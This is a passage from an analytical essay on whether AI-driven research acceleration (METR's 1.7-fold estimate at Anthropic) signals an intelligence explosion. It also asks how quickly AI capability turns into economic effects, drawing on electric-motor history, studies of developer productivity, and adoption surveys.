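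METR's result was unlikely under their model. They calculated, as above, that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They therefore tried several simpler methods and a filtered version of the model, which keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

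| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | February 2027 |

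The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods use data from the same company over roughly the same year. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the company's progress, several of the dates are too early. The straight-line method is the most interesting because it assumes that progress will not accelerate any further and still gives 2027. To reject that date, someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming would still have to dispute the recent rate of progress or the level of ability the forecasters think such a researcher needs.

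It is also worth asking how far a single surprising report should move anyone. Take a forecaster who fully trusted the old model and so gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting what it did if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it was much smaller. The probability after the report is

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

This forecaster should still think METR probably overestimated. To consider the speed-up more likely than not, they would have to think METR's result was at least 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted METR's evidence more than their own model, which is understandable, since they had had to correct the model or its predecessor several times. They also published quickly and warned that their new calculations might contain errors.

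Other people were less surprised. thezvi had already expected a large acceleration and made only small changes, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Paul Christiano's Hinton Lectures, which warned of a possible AI takeover within three years, were about as urgent as the new forecasts.

### Reasons to doubt an imminent explosion

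In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. He noted that benchmark scores across the industry were rising at about their usual rate, and he saw little improvement on real research tasks at OpenAI. METR's result only partly answers the first point, because it concerns one company and relies on models that nobody outside that company could test in September. It does little to answer the second, because Anthropic's index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

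Economists have a more general objection, which is much older than either set of data. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that when a process needs several things at once, the one that is hardest to improve ends up setting the pace. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose that half of a project's time goes on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for computers. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the second half stays the same, the whole project goes

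1 / (0.5/12 + 0.5) = 1.85 times as fast

That is close to what METR measured. But in this example, most of the benefit has already been gained. Making the thinking 24 times as fast would raise the total only to 1.92, and infinitely fast thinking would raise it to 2. METR's measurement could therefore reflect a one-time gain that is close to its limit, rather than the start of an explosion.

The equal split is invented, and there are ways round the limit. An AI with better judgement about which experiments to run would need fewer of them, and companies keep buying more chips. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, it says it is not confident in the conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

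Diminishing returns are the remaining objection, and none of the new evidence settles it. A company with r = 0.7 would also speed up at first when it began using AI for research, because its research effort would suddenly increase a lot. It would slow down later, as each improvement took more work than the last one had saved.

### What would show a self-sustaining loop?

METR measured faster gains on well-specified tasks at one company and estimated, with much less certainty, that AI caused most of them. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires that the faster progress produce AI that speeds up research even more, and so on, without people adding more effort each time. The best public hint of this is that AI's contribution seems to be growing. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up Anthropic's progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November.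 But two uncertain numbers can't show whether growth is accelerating, and this increase also fits a one-time gain that levels off at 2-fold.

The next two years should help distinguish between the possibilities. The table assumes a company that is progressing at twice its old rate at the end of 2026. It shows the total progress the company would make from then on, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

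| What happens to the pace | By mid-2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls back to the old rate | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| It doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

By the middle of 2027, a company whose pace kept doubling would be only 20% ahead of one whose pace had stopped rising. METR's estimate of 1.9 could be too high by about that much, or too low by more. By the end of 2028, the first company would have made more than twice as much progress as the second, a gap large enough to detect even with rough measurements.

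Even a pace that doubled every year would not prove AI was the cause, because a company could also speed up by buying chips faster or hiring more people. Researchers would have to track chip purchases and hiring too, as METR did at Anthropic. They would also need to measure less clearly defined work, such as choosing which question to study, since AI can't do all of the research until it can do that. If AI came to do most of this work and progress still didn't speed up, that would count heavily against Good's argument. Outsiders might learn of either result late, because companies have not released their fastest models.

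## Does fast progress in capability mean fast change in the world?

A model that its maker keeps in-house has little effect on anyone else, and even after a release people have to find uses for it. Extreme predictions about AI often combine a claim that AI will be able to do something by a certain date with a claim that the world will change because of it. One example is "By 2029 AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work alone, so most software companies will have let their programmers go." METR's trend is evidence about the first half of that sentence, but not about how long companies take to trust a new system or whether customers would order more software if it became cheaper.

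### Between a capability and its effects

Many employers need a success rate closer to 99% than to METR's usual 50%. With β equal to 1 in METR's formula, the tasks that a system completes 99% of the time are 1/99 as long as its time horizon. For a horizon of 40 hours, that is about 24 minutes. Going from 24 minutes to 40 hours takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. On these assumptions, poor reliability delays a use of AI but doesn't rule it out. However, METR has too few tasks to check such a figure, and success could level off at 95% no matter how short the task is.

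Somebody also has to pay for checking. Suppose a person needs w hours to do a job and c hours to check an AI system's attempt, and redoes the job whenever the attempt is wrong. If the system succeeds with probability p, each job takes the person an average of

c + (1 − p) × w

hours. This is less than w only if p is greater than c/w. A programmer who can check eight hours' work in one hour gains from a system that succeeds more than one time in eight. If checking takes six hours, the system has to succeed more than three times in four.

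An employer that adopts an AI system has to connect it to old databases, decide who answers for its mistakes and change other people's jobs. Safety rules can add delays that have little to do with intelligence, such as the years of trials a new drug needs. Physical work needs machines that somebody has to build and maintain.

Better models shorten some of these waits. They need less checking and can write much of the software that connects them to a company's records, but they can't make a five-year trial finish in one year.

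### Electric motors in factories

American factories took about forty years to get the main benefit of the electric motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain how rapid innovation could coincide with slow productivity growth, as it did in the computer age.

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. But most early motors replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms.

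The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others. These changes worked best in a new factory, but David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that it didn't pay to replace an old one that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper for factories only after about 1914–1917, as large regional power stations replaced factories' own generators.

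| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probable first use |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Electric motors spread through factories at a fairly steady pace. They supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899, 50% in 1919 and 80% in 1929. The ratio of electric to other power grew roughly 15% a year in both periods, as it would on a logistic curve.

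Productivity rose much less steadily. For about three decades, manufacturers' output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity rose faster than in the decade before in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. In 1915, after thirty years of electric motors, a sceptic could reasonably have concluded that they made little difference.

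David and Wright give the motor only part of the credit. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better while they were building new factories.

### Programmers write more than they ship

Effects should appear early in software, because programmers adopted AI quickly and much of their work is easy to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. The company set no limits on the use of AI tools, so the tools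 had an unusually good chance of succeeding there.

Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level, but only in the tenth month. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14–18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

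Like the old factories, the company's older code benefited less from new technology. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

With the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the added code accomplished.

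In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

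| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to do part of the work at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight (an assumption for this example), the standard formula is

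output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is what arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%, and a second stage of the same kind reduces that gain to 10%. So releases can't rise much further unless human work at the later stages also speeds up.

The three economists also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers had launched more new apps since mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish these explanations and don't include software that companies write for their own use.

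Estimates for programmers as a whole can be much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised the amount of code programmers contribute online by only 3.6%.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% said they did, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures aren't comparable because the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

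*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that under the old question, the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, a rate that would double it in 16 months. Under the new question, it rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. TechInformed reports that businesses had predicted this well, since just over 20% had said they expected to be using AI by then. In 2023, they had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%.

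The answer also depends on whom one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

In all these figures, a shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a company that hands whole projects to agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, doubling about every two months. The Census would have counted that company as one AI user throughout. AI use within companies can therefore grow much faster than the number of companies using it.

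AI adoption is also uneven across industries. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that information, professional services, education and finance lead nationally, while agriculture, transport and construction lag.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models were already beating experts on some biology tests when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether they helped novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks such as growing cells. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Only 4 of the 77 people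 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

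The models in the trial are now more than a year old. If time horizons have doubled every four months, they have doubled about four times since the trial began, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The trial is good evidence that models can be less helpful in practice than their test scores suggest, but we can't infer much from it about how helpful today's models would be.

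### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such delays will continue. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. Narayanan's slides on the paper distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the slower spread of those products among users. According to Prospect, the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly.

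One of their reasons is safety in places such as hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It missed about two thirds of the patients who developed the condition. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new programs slowly. Narayanan also cites an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

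By November 2026, some commentators accepted that people in the AI industry had been right about how fast AI would improve, and found the absence of an economic boom or mass unemployment all the more puzzling. They have a good point about track records, since someone who correctly predicted benchmark scores deserves much less trust when forecasting jobs than when forecasting benchmarks. But the lack of disruption so far is weak evidence about the 2030s, because most slow technological revolutions would also look like this at the start.

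*ai is not normal technology* makes a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still depart later from the path of earlier technologies. Other critics point out that AI already spreads without institutions' permission. A patient can consult a chatbot before any hospital buys one, and this kind of use doesn't require rebuilding a factory. These critics also expect self-improving AI to overcome obstacles that look permanent today, but that depends on an intelligence explosion, which is still disputed.

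The most important difference between AI and the motor is that a motor could not redesign the factory. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does could join a company much like a new employee, then help reorganise the work. It still couldn't sign a prescription or fix a roof, so this argument applies better to software companies than to hospitals and builders.

Adoption may also jump once AI crosses a threshold of usefulness, even if capability improves smoothly. In the earlier example of an eight-hour job that takes six hours to check, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about 67% of the time. The job then takes 8.7 hours of the person's time on average, so the employer is better off without AI. Doubling the horizon to 32 hours raises the success rate to 80% and cuts the average time to 7.6 hours, so the employer is now better off using AI.

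For a whole economy to jump, many firms would have to cross their thresholds at about the same time. If some need one hour to check AI's work and others need seven, they will adopt it years apart and the total gain will rise smoothly. American manufacturers in the 1920s did adopt electric motors at about the same time, helped by cheap power and good conditions for investment. Such a jump also ends, because a factory that has put a motor on every machine can't get the same gain again.

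### From a capability date to an effect date

For digital work that people can check quickly, it is reasonable to guess that a useful capability will take one or two years to greatly change how much a willing company produces. The company that He and colleagues describe took ten months to double its pull requests, with generous budgets and pressure from its leaders. Effects on finished products take longer, and we can't tell from Demirer and colleagues' results when releases will catch up with code.

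The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 21% in about six months, so the odds of a firm using it were growing by about 47% a year, roughly three times as fast as the odds for electric motors. If the odds kept growing at that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029 and 80% by mid-2033. This extrapolation is rough, since a rise of two points instead of three would push the date for half of firms back to 2031. Productivity might jump sooner or later than either date, as it did with motors.

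These delays occurred with tools much weaker than the ones in extreme predictions, and better tools could shorten them, mostly in work that requires no licence or physical labour. But the prediction about programmers at the start of this section allows almost no delay. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in May 2027, but a system that succeeds at month-long projects 99% of the time comes only in the summer of 2029. For the prediction to come true, most software companies would have to replace their programmers within a few months of that, or do so earlier, while the system still made frequent mistakes.
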